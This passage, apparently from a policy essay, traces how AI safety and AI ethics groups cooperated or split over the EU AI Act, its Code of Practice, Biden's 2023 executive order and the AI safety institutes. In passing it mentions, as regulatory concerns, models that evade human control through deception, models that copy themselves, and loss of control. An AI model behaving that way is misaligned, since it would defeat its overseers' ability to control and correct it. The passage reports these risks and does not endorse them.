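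Still, an appeal to incomplete theorizing isn't enough to dismiss the charge. Sunstein thinks people should usually leave one another's deepest commitments alone, but he makes an exception for commitments that reject the basic dignity of all human beings. Someone who sincerely believes that longtermism descends from eugenics and still carries its prejudices therefore has grounds in Sunstein's theory to refuse the coalition. Any answer has to rely on facts about the particular partner, such as what its leaders have said and whom it has harmed or helped.

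Lazar and Nelson's objection is much easier to answer. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes their target as a narrow technical approach, and they did not accuse safety researchers of bad values. Safety researchers can do the sociotechnical work the two asked for and still be concerned about catastrophe, and some have. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between the groups, finds that the outcomes they want overlap significantly, and proposes research that would extend safety work in this direction.

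On policy, the conflict of values divides the safety community about as sharply as it divides safety from ethics. Gebru and Torres want developers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of general-purpose ones. People who signed the pause letter wanted to stop training ever more powerful general models, for very different reasons. Both groups could support the same restriction on such models, but a safety researcher at an AI company who hopes to build AGI carefully could not, however much they cared about fairness.

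## The EU AI Act: rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence and the first comprehensive AI law in the world. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, after more than three years of debate involving both communities. The Act began as a law about uses of AI that could violate people's rights, the ethics community's usual focus. During the negotiations, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. Safety advocates had wanted such rules since the first draft.

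### Two sets of duties

The high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses, such as assessing job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding who gets welfare benefits. A company that builds a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, govern its training data, document how it works, and test its accuracy and robustness. Organisations that use the system have lighter duties, including human oversight.

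The general-purpose rules apply whatever the model is for. Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. Tech Policy Press explains that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold set in the Act, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it. The Act defines systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Both safety and ethics advocates could see their concerns in that definition, which helped get the rule adopted but later caused problems.

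### From exemption to duty

The Commission's draft, published in April 2021, based duties on a system's use, so they did not apply to a model with no particular use. The Mozilla Foundation later pointed out that this would exempt the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. A small firm that built a hiring tool on a large company's model would have had to meet the requirements alone, without being able to see how the large company had trained the model.

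Digital-rights groups focused at first on the rules for high-risk uses. In *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), more than 110 organisations set out nine goals. These included requiring users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights before deploying it, widening bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition, and giving the people affected a right to an explanation and a remedy. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups, drafted the statement with nine other organisations. None of the goals dealt with general-purpose models, but FLI signed alongside migrants', disability and anti-racism groups. The earliest documented cooperation on the Act therefore centred on the ethics community's priorities.

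FLI's own priority was ending the exemption for general-purpose AI systems. Its paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) borrowed an argument from ALLAI, an organisation focused on responsible AI, that leaving these systems out of the Act could stifle innovation. The same month, the French government proposed including them.

On 25 October 2022 ten organisations sent the European Parliament a joint letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). Eight were digital-rights and civil-liberties groups, including EDRi, Access Now, Panoptykon and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The other two were FLI and The Future Society, an AI governance think tank close to the safety community. The ten organisations argued that hundreds of products depend on models made by a handful of rich companies. Any flaw in a model therefore appears in all the products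 built on it, they said, and the firms building those products can neither see nor fix it. They concluded that model providers should meet all of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, while the firms using the models should handle whatever depends on the particular use.

This is the clearest cross-community coalition in the history of the Act, with named organisations from both sides, one text and one demand. It is also very close to an incompletely theorized agreement. The signatories mentioned extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaks of personal data, but not loss of control or extinction. *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022) presented the letter just below an item on nuclear war. It is less clear who started the letter. FLI wrote in the newsletter that it had "joined nine other" groups, but *Civil society letter GPAIS October 2022* (2022),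 on FLI's website, lists FLI as the author.

The letter's signatories acknowledged that both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had already proposed provisions on general-purpose AI. They asked for strong rules, which they did not get at first. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the Council proposed in late 2022 to apply some high-risk requirements to these systems but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. The Council's text also let a provider avoid responsibility by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, unless the provider had good reason to expect misuse.

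### ChatGPT and the April 2023 statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five weeks after the joint letter. By spring 2023 the exemption was a public controversy, and that April a group of researchers published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now led the work with Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of DAIR, and with colleagues at Mozilla, Yale and the AI company Hugging Face.

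The researchers argued mainly that some harms originate in the model itself. If a model has learned hateful language or private medical records from its training data, a firm that adapts it for a hospital inherits the problem and usually can't inspect the data. Rules that apply only once the model is adapted for the hospital therefore come too late, they argued. They wanted duties throughout a model's development and a definition broad enough to cover more than chatbots. They called the Council's disclaimer clause a dangerous loophole. They also warned against writing narrow tests into the law, because no stable method of evaluation covered the whole range of harms.

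Most of the signatories came from the ethics community, but they also included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, several researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and four people from The Future Society. Gebru, who had publicly attacked the pause letter only weeks before, signed alongside people who worry about catastrophe to ask for the same rule.

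Still, the arrangement was looser than the October letter. The safety researchers signed as individuals. None of the nine institutional signatories was a safety organisation, and FLI does not appear. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, introduced the statement by citing Gebru on the need to regulate AI "rather than being distracted by hype". The safety researchers had joined a campaign that the ethics community designed and described in its own terms.

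The release of ChatGPT probably explains much of what lawmakers did afterwards, but it can't explain why they took up the subject, because the French proposal, the first provisions in both institutions and the joint letter all came earlier. Before ChatGPT, governments were content to leave the details to the Commission. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a position with specific duties for "foundation models", a near-synonym for general-purpose models, and by then millions of people had used one. Providers would have to disclose data sources, known limitations and foreseeable risks. The coalition did useful work by supplying an argument and a remedy before the public was interested, but it is hard to trace any particular clause of the Act to either document.

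Companies lobbied against stricter rules throughout. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes years of direct pressure from US technology firms, the role of industry-funded experts, and a late intervention by the US government.

### France, Germany and Italy object

The three institutions spent the second half of 2023 in "trilogues", the closed negotiations that settle the text of an EU law. In July, the *FLI Position Paper* (2023) by Brakel and Uuk set out FLI's demands for this stage, which included a European AI Office. The largest member states then tried to remove the new rules. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* records that France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper on 18 November asking for a code of conduct instead of legal duties on foundation models. Euractiv (2023), which saw the paper, reported that there would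 be no sanctions at first under the proposal.

France had argued for the opposite eighteen months earlier. Since then, a promising French model developer, Mistral AI, had emerged and complained loudly about the burden of compliance. Germany also had a developer, Aleph Alpha. The Commission then proposed a compromise requiring providers of powerful models to document them and submit to monitoring. Fortune (2023) called it "weak sauce" compared with the Parliament's version.

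Both communities objected, mostly separately. FLI's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens, and that biased training data leads to discrimination whatever the product developer does. Amnesty International's *EU* (2023) accused the three governments of giving in to the technology industry and discussed policing, welfare and borders. Verfassungsblog (2023) reported that a group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning of a "historic failure". On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, listed the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and FLI among groups "across the ideological spectrum" that wanted requirements.

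The one joint effort in these weeks came about a fortnight before the decisive talks, when FLI signed Avaaz's *A Call for Strong Protections of Fundamental Rights* with eleven other organisations, including the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, AI Forensics and a public-service union. The signatories combined demands on both parts of the Act, asking negotiators to keep compulsory fundamental-rights assessments for all high-risk uses, public and private, and not to rely on voluntary codes alone to regulate general-purpose models.

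In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. The three governments had failed to remove the rules, though the deal kept a code that companies can use to show they comply. The advocates had powerful support. The Parliament insisted on requirements, the Spanish government, which chaired the Council, favoured two tiers, and Europe's association of small digital firms wanted the model makers to do their share of the work. The European elections due in June 2024 also gave everyone a reason to settle. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see the outcome as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but question whether authorities can enforce it.

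### Coordination, and its limits

The signature lists give a fair picture of when the two sides worked together.

| Date | Main demand | Ethics and digital-rights side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Stronger high-risk rules and more bans | EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and many others | FLI |
| October 2022 | Full duties on general-purpose providers | EDRi, Access Now, Panoptykon and five others | FLI, The Future Society |
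| April 2023 | No exemption for general-purpose AI | AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society and others | Individual researchers only |
| July 2023 | Rights assessments, bans, general-purpose duties | EDRi, Amnesty and about 150 in all | Neither FLI nor The Future Society |
| September 2023 | No self-classification of high-risk systems | 118 groups, including EDRi and Amnesty | Neither FLI nor The Future Society |
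| November 2023 | Rights assessments and no reliance on voluntary codes | Civil Liberties Union for Europe, AI Forensics and others | FLI |

The July statement, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, demanded clear duties for providers of general-purpose models, so disagreement on that point can't be why FLI didn't sign. The reason might be the statement's long list of bans on surveillance by police and border authorities, or that nobody asked FLI to sign.

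The September statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), addressed the most important weakness in the high-risk rules. The Commission's draft automatically classified a system for a listed use as high-risk. The Parliament and the Council both added exceptions that let a developer decide that its own system posed no significant risk and so avoid the duties. The 118 groups asked for the original wording, but the final Act still lets a provider classify its system out of the high-risk category under certain conditions. It also requires rights assessments mainly from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and banks and insurers for certain uses.

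The two sides coordinated on general-purpose models for a letter or two at a time and campaigned in parallel otherwise. On the high-risk rules, FLI helped twice and stayed out of the two largest efforts. The ethics side's attention also moved to police AI, the subject of Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), which 70 groups and 34 experts sent on 8 December while the final talks were still running. On high-risk uses, the rights groups faced opposition from interior ministries and most of the technology industry, so FLI's absence may not be why they did worse there.

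### Which risks does a company have to look for?

The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks but leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that follow it have an accepted way to show that they comply with the law. Somebody had to list the risks for the code, which turned the problem with a joint demand for audits into a practical one.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission's AI Office and took comments from companies, academics and campaigners on each version. The drafters included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns about loss of control over AI, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had signed the April 2023 statement.

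The first draft, in November 2024, named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, still objected that the list neglected proven threats to fundamental rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* similarly argued that effort spent on the more speculative categories would leave too little for better-documented harms. Eighteen months earlier, Hugging Face's policy director had helped to lead the statement that safety researchers signed. The old disagreement returned as soon as the question changed from whether to regulate the models to which risks the regulation should address.

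Later drafts made things worse for the rights groups. The second put discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights into a lower tier of "additional" risks, and the third, in March 2025, made that tier optional. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) traces the change to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk is systemic only if a model's unusually advanced capabilities cause it. That reading covers help with building a biological weapon, which requires a very capable model, but it excludes most of the ethics community's concerns, such as discrimination, which even a mediocre model can cause.

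Two organisations on the safety side joined the protest even though loss of control was still on the compulsory list. The Future Society and Pour Demain, a think tank that works on risks from advanced AI, signed *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) with the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, CDT's European office, the children's-rights group 5Rights and others. The sixteen signatories, who did not include FLI, objected that companies would now choose which risks to rights they examined rather than investigate what their models could do. Outside assessors would then check only the risks the company had chosen, which would also weaken independent assessment, a major concern of safety groups.

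The signatories also answered the drafters' reasons for the change. The drafters had suggested that companies could build on their existing safety frameworks. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks left out human rights and child sexual abuse material. The drafters had also claimed that such harms arise in products rather than models. The signatories replied that training and fine-tuning shape these harms, and that the Act gives model providers duties regardless of anyone else's. They cited the safety community's main scientific review, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, as evidence that general-purpose models discriminate.

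The letter may have helped a little. The final Code, published in July 2025, always requires signatories to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not on the list, but companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, which is more than the third draft required. The members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission with the same objection in the same week as the campaigners, and the Commission probably found them harder to ignore.

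The companies had more access than either. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025), Kroet reports Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that large firms had structural advantages in the drafting. Kroet also notes that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

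The human-rights group WITNESS welcomed the final text's safeguards and its provisions on outside evaluation, but criticised the closed-door talks with industry. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that several members of Parliament from different parties alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and a weakening of the rules on risk assessment. Those would be losses for both communities. The ethics side also lost its place on the compulsory list, while the risks that safety advocates fear most all stayed on it.

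### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025 as part of a wider package of changes to digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as employment, education, policing and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

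The official reason was practical. The European technical standards that companies were meant to rely on were late, and the law firm CMS notes that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Lobbying also had some effect. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes an exemption for AI in machinery to pressure from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the manufacturers Siemens and ASML.

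The high-risk rules do not look durable. They are still law, and IAPP considers the Act's basic structure intact. But their main duties have never applied, and opponents have until December 2027 to ask for a further delay.

The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the Omnibus's changes. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could not fine providers of these models until August 2026, so there is hardly any record of enforcement yet. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

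The coalition may not explain the difference, even though both communities had fought for the general-purpose rules and mostly one had fought for the high-risk rules. The general-purpose rules were also easier to administer, because their Code was finished while the standards for high-risk systems were not, and because a single office in Brussels enforces them instead of authorities in 27 countries. They also bind a few very large companies, whereas the high-risk rules reach thousands of ordinary European businesses whose governments are ready to speak up for them.

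The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The signatories of the March 2025 letter had wanted model providers to treat both kinds of material as systemic risks, so the ban addresses one of their concerns through a different measure. PubAffairs Bruxelles reports that the Omnibus delayed the duty to watermark AI-generated content until the same date. Both the pause letter's signatories and Gebru's group had wanted watermarking in 2023.

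Opposition to reopening the Act came from digital-rights groups. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl called the Commission's plans for the AI Act and several privacy laws an "unprecedented attack" on digital rights, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre. It is unclear whether safety groups did anything substantial to defend the high-risk rules. They had less at stake than the rights groups, because the Omnibus left in force the rules for general-purpose models, which they cared about most.

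## The 2023 US executive order and the government AI safety institutes

While European negotiators were still arguing over the AI Act, President Biden acted without waiting for Congress. On 30 October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110, which contains over 100 requirements by the count of Congress's audit office (GAO, 2025). The next president can cancel such an order without Congress too.

### Two agendas in one document

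The full text of the executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), opens with eight principles. The first concerns safety and security, including biological and cyber threats. Others cover workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

The safety community's main gain was a requirement that companies tell the government about "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Biden's examples were models that might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. He imposed the requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence.

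Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, but they could still release a model that did badly. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, these requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

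The ethics community's main gain was a set of rules for the government's own use of AI. Biden told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for any federal use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. The practices came partly from the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Agencies would have to consult the public, check their data, look for and reduce discrimination, tell people when they were using AI, and provide human review of adverse decisions. Most of the other provisions on workers, consumers and civil rights asked agencies to write guidance or enforce existing laws.

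The safety and ethics agendas hardly overlap in the executive order. It defines red-teaming broadly enough to include testing for discriminatory outputs. But until official guidance existed, the tests that companies had to report concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and models that copy themselves, so a company that found its model was racist did not have to report it.

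### Who shaped each part

In August 2023 nine civil-rights and technology groups publicly asked Biden to make the Blueprint the centrepiece of his order. They included the NAACP, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Public Knowledge and Data & Society, according to the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public* (2023). A month later more than 60 civil-rights, labour and technology-policy groups repeated the demand, according to Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023). In their letter, published by CDT (2023), they asked for the Blueprint to bind every agency, contractor and grantee, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security.

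The letter writers got part of what they asked for. The minimum practices draw on the Blueprint, but Biden did not make the whole document binding, and OMB's rules left out national security systems. The letters probably strengthened the case for the practices, though the White House had written the Blueprint itself and may have intended to use it anyway. Alondra Nelson led the work on the Blueprint as a White House official and later joined Seth Lazar in asking for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety.

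People close to the safety community worked more quietly. Most of what is public about their role comes from a September 2024 letter by Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter questioned Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation. Cruz noted that Matheny had publicly acknowledged helping the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations, while Politico reported "substantial" written drafts, mainly for the section on safety and security. Cruz added that all six recommendations a RAND official made to Congress in September 2023 appear in the order. He wanted to discredit both RAND and the order, but RAND doesn't deny having contributed.

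Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the safety community's largest donor, gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI, according to Cruz. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while working in the White House, hired Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded and that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan, who became one of Biden's main technology advisers, told the newspaper that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The article does not establish that he drafted any part of the order.

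Deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed ran the effort, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. Biden questioned technology executives and civil-society advocates at several meetings, Fortune (2023) reported. The White House could therefore combine the two sides' demands without either side talking to the other. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes a Politico analysis that interpreted the order's huge scale as an attempt "to paper over the growing tension between Washington's rival AI factions".

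That reading fits the evidence. None of the nine groups behind the August letter came from the safety community, and RAND's drafts dealt with the part of the order that civil-rights groups had said least about. The order shows that one government can adopt both agendas at once, but not that a coalition of the two communities won it.

### Bletchley

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British government had centred the agenda on "frontier AI". In September, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023) had argued for a wider agenda. It warned that a definition of safety based mainly on extreme risks would exclude every existing system. It also suggested that the two agendas could share tools, since testing before release and holding developers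 accountable would help against many kinds of harm.

The government admitted few campaigners to the summit. Just before it began, more than 100 organisations and individuals, with the Trades Union Congress among the organisers, complained to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that he had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Some attendees made the same complaint in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), signed by seven organisations and five individuals. The signatories pointed out that the government had invited "only a small subset" of the groups working on AI, and warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts would give technology companies still more power.

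The signatories asked governments to enforce existing laws first, and then to require independent testing, impose legal liability and give regulators stronger powers. For any new institutes, they asked that researchers study AI where people use it and not only in laboratories, that companies not be left to evaluate their own systems, and that governments not use the need for more research as a reason to delay protections.

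AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT signed the communiqué, as did Nelson and the researcher Deborah Raji. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, was the only signatory from the safety side. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre had also signed the April 2023 statement on general-purpose AI. The communiqué therefore only just counts as a cross-community document. As in April, people from the safety side supported a text written mostly in the ethics community's terms.

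Attendance was a little broader than the complaint might suggest. The head of Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaigners, chaired a session there on what national policymakers should do. Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit* says participants in that session clearly recognised that governments should not have to choose between current and future harms. It also says 25 organisations held a parallel "AI Fringe" for people who had no seat at the summit.

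At the summit, governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, and the UK and the US announced their AI safety institutes. The UK institute grew out of the government's taskforce on foundation models. Ministers gave it a wide brief, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. They announced this brief the day after the communiqué, too soon to have been a response to it. The US institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency that cannot regulate companies. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model.

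The ethics community's new funding that week came from philanthropy. Kamala Harris announced a $200 million initiative by ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, for AI that protects rights and workers. Governments had taken on safety testing at taxpayers' expense, while much of the work on present harms still depended on donors.

### The letters to Congress

Congress had not established the US institute by law, so a new president could close or redirect it. Its supporters spent 2024 trying to change that. In April, more than 90 organisations, companies and universities asked Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work. *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (Gastfriend, 2024) names five organisers: Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards; the Center for AI Safety; the Federation of American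 Scientists; BSA, the software industry's association; and Public Knowledge.

By the autumn of its first year, the institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test major models before release, and had helped to form an international network of similar bodies, as Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* describes. Committees in both chambers had approved bills to establish the institute in law, with support from both parties. On 21 October, ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, sent congressional leaders a letter from over 60 companies, non-profits and universities, asking them to pass final legislation before the end of the year.

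ITI and ARI (2024) allied safety advocates with the industry they wanted to restrain, with very little involvement from the ethics community. Three safety organisations, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Policy and FAR AI, signed alongside Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. AI Now, Data & Society, DAIR, CDT and the Leadership Conference did not sign. The clearest link to the groups that had campaigned for the Blueprint is Public Knowledge, which had also signed the August 2023 civil-rights letter.

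The letter was still an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the signatories backed the same policy for different reasons. Safety groups wanted a competent public body to look for dangerous capabilities, while companies wanted predictable, voluntary standards. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, the group's president, Brad Carson, emphasised "voluntary standards and testing". The letter's case is based on American leadership, innovation and national security, and it does not mention discrimination. Ethics groups may not have been asked to sign, or may have seen little benefit in it for the people they represent.

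In November the Center for AI Policy organised one more appeal, from twelve organisations (*Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End*, Center for AI Policy, 2024). Congress finished its term in January 2025 without passing either bill.

Timing and politics probably both contributed. The two chambers had different bills to reconcile and only a few weeks left after the November election. Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order, and after winning the presidency and the Senate they had little reason to rush through a law for an institute he had created. Cruz, who was about to chair the responsible Senate committee, had already called NIST's safety standards "woke".

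Cruz's September letter also shows a drawback of combining the two agendas. He quoted Harris's broad definition of AI safety, which mentioned vulnerable groups, as evidence that "safety" was a pretext for controlling speech. His footnote for the definition cites an essay in which Brian Chen of Data & Society had criticised Harris's speech from the opposite direction. Her definition had been a concession to critics who found the safety agenda too narrow, but to Cruz it made model testing look like part of a campaign against conservatives. He also objected to the reporting duty itself, so a narrower definition might not have won him over.

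### What remained of the order

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Three days later he ordered his advisers to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under it (Federal Register, 2025).

The reporting duty for the largest models ended immediately. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it. The safety community lost the only part of the order that imposed a substantial new obligation on AI companies.

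OMB's minimum practices lasted longer. In December 2023, The Leadership Conference (2023) urged OMB not to weaken its draft memo, and OMB issued the final version, M-24-10, in March 2024. The Center for American Progress (2024), one of the nine groups behind the August letter, welcomed its "specific minimum risk management practices". Agencies had to comply by December 2024 or stop using noncompliant AI systems. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories of AI into one called "high-impact" and gave agencies another year to comply.

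| Requirement for agencies | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system before use | Yes | Yes |
| Write an impact assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor the system in use | Yes | Yes |
| Train staff and keep human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review or appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce discrimination as a separate step | Yes | No |
| Notify people whom a decision harms | Yes | No |
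| Let people opt out in favour of a human, where practicable | Yes | No |

The practices survived, but without the parts that dealt most directly with discrimination and people's power to object. Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* quotes the White House's description of the change as "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration". A person who loses a benefit because of faulty software may still have a right to human review, but will find that right harder to use if nobody has to reveal that software was involved.

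The memo's practices will only matter if agencies carry them out and somebody checks. The Center for American Progress points out that most agencies ignored a 2020 OMB instruction to list the laws under which they could regulate AI.

### The two institutes by late 2026

Britain's institute has fared better. It survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, and in February 2025 the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute thereby lost the part of its 2023 brief that the ethics community cared about most. In 2025 it said its budget was about £66 million a year, and in December 2026 it was still doing its core work of studying the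 risks of frontier models.

The US institute lost much more of its standing. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards cyber, biological and chemical risks and the assessment of foreign models. It remained a small office that tested models by agreement with companies. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

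More capable models made the subject urgent again. In May 2026 Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, some of whom discussed federal safety reviews before disagreements slowed them down. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it until Congress had a better idea of the cost. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that in September some House Democrats were still asking the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards.

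Meanwhile the centre was losing its independence. Its director resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In September the government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official term for AI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). News reports soon called the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had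 stopped publishing its research.

An office that tests models for the president's staff and publishes nothing may still be useful to the government, but it is much less useful to anyone outside government, including the safety groups that campaigned for the office. The UK institute is close to being a durable policy, at least for its security work. The US centre has kept its staff and some money, but no statute ever protected its role, and it has lost most of its public function.

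### Why the security work fared better

Security testing had powerful supporters in both parties. Officials with no interest in AI ethics may still want to know whether a model can break into a power station, and companies may welcome a government laboratory's help in finding out. Work on bias had very little support in the new administration. In his January 2025 order, Trump called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", wording that treats the ethics community's work as the problem. Alarm over new models in 2026 gave officials fresh reasons to keep testing for cyber risks, but they had no comparable new reason to test for discrimination.

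The institutes' form also made the two agendas easy to separate, since a laboratory can drop one subject and keep its staff, computers and agreements with companies. The October 2024 coalition offered little protection against bias being dropped, because hardly any of its members had a stake in keeping it.

The reporting duty was a security measure, and it was the first to go, while most of OMB's practices, which began as an ethics demand, remain. It is therefore too simple to say that security lasted and ethics did not. The burden on companies explains the pattern at least as well. Voluntary testing suited them and OMB's practices bind agencies, but companies could not refuse the reporting duty.

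The 2024 bills would have changed little. They would have established the institute in law, but it continued without them, and they left out both the reporting duty and the civil-rights provisions. A statute might have helped the centre resist a move under the White House, especially if Congress had required it to publish its findings. Congress would still have had to approve its budget, and the president's appointees would still have set its priorities.

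OMB's memos are a better guide to what a statute can do. The AI in Government Act, which Trump signed in December 2020, requires OMB to issue guidance on federal AI and keep it up to date. That helps explain why his administration replaced Biden's memo instead of cancelling it. The law also requires OMB to identify ways of finding and reducing discriminatory effects, but the 2025 memo has much less on that subject than Biden's. Congress had required a memo without specifying what agencies must do about discrimination, so a hostile administration could comply and still remove most of what the civil-rights groups had won.

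## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to the enacted SB 53

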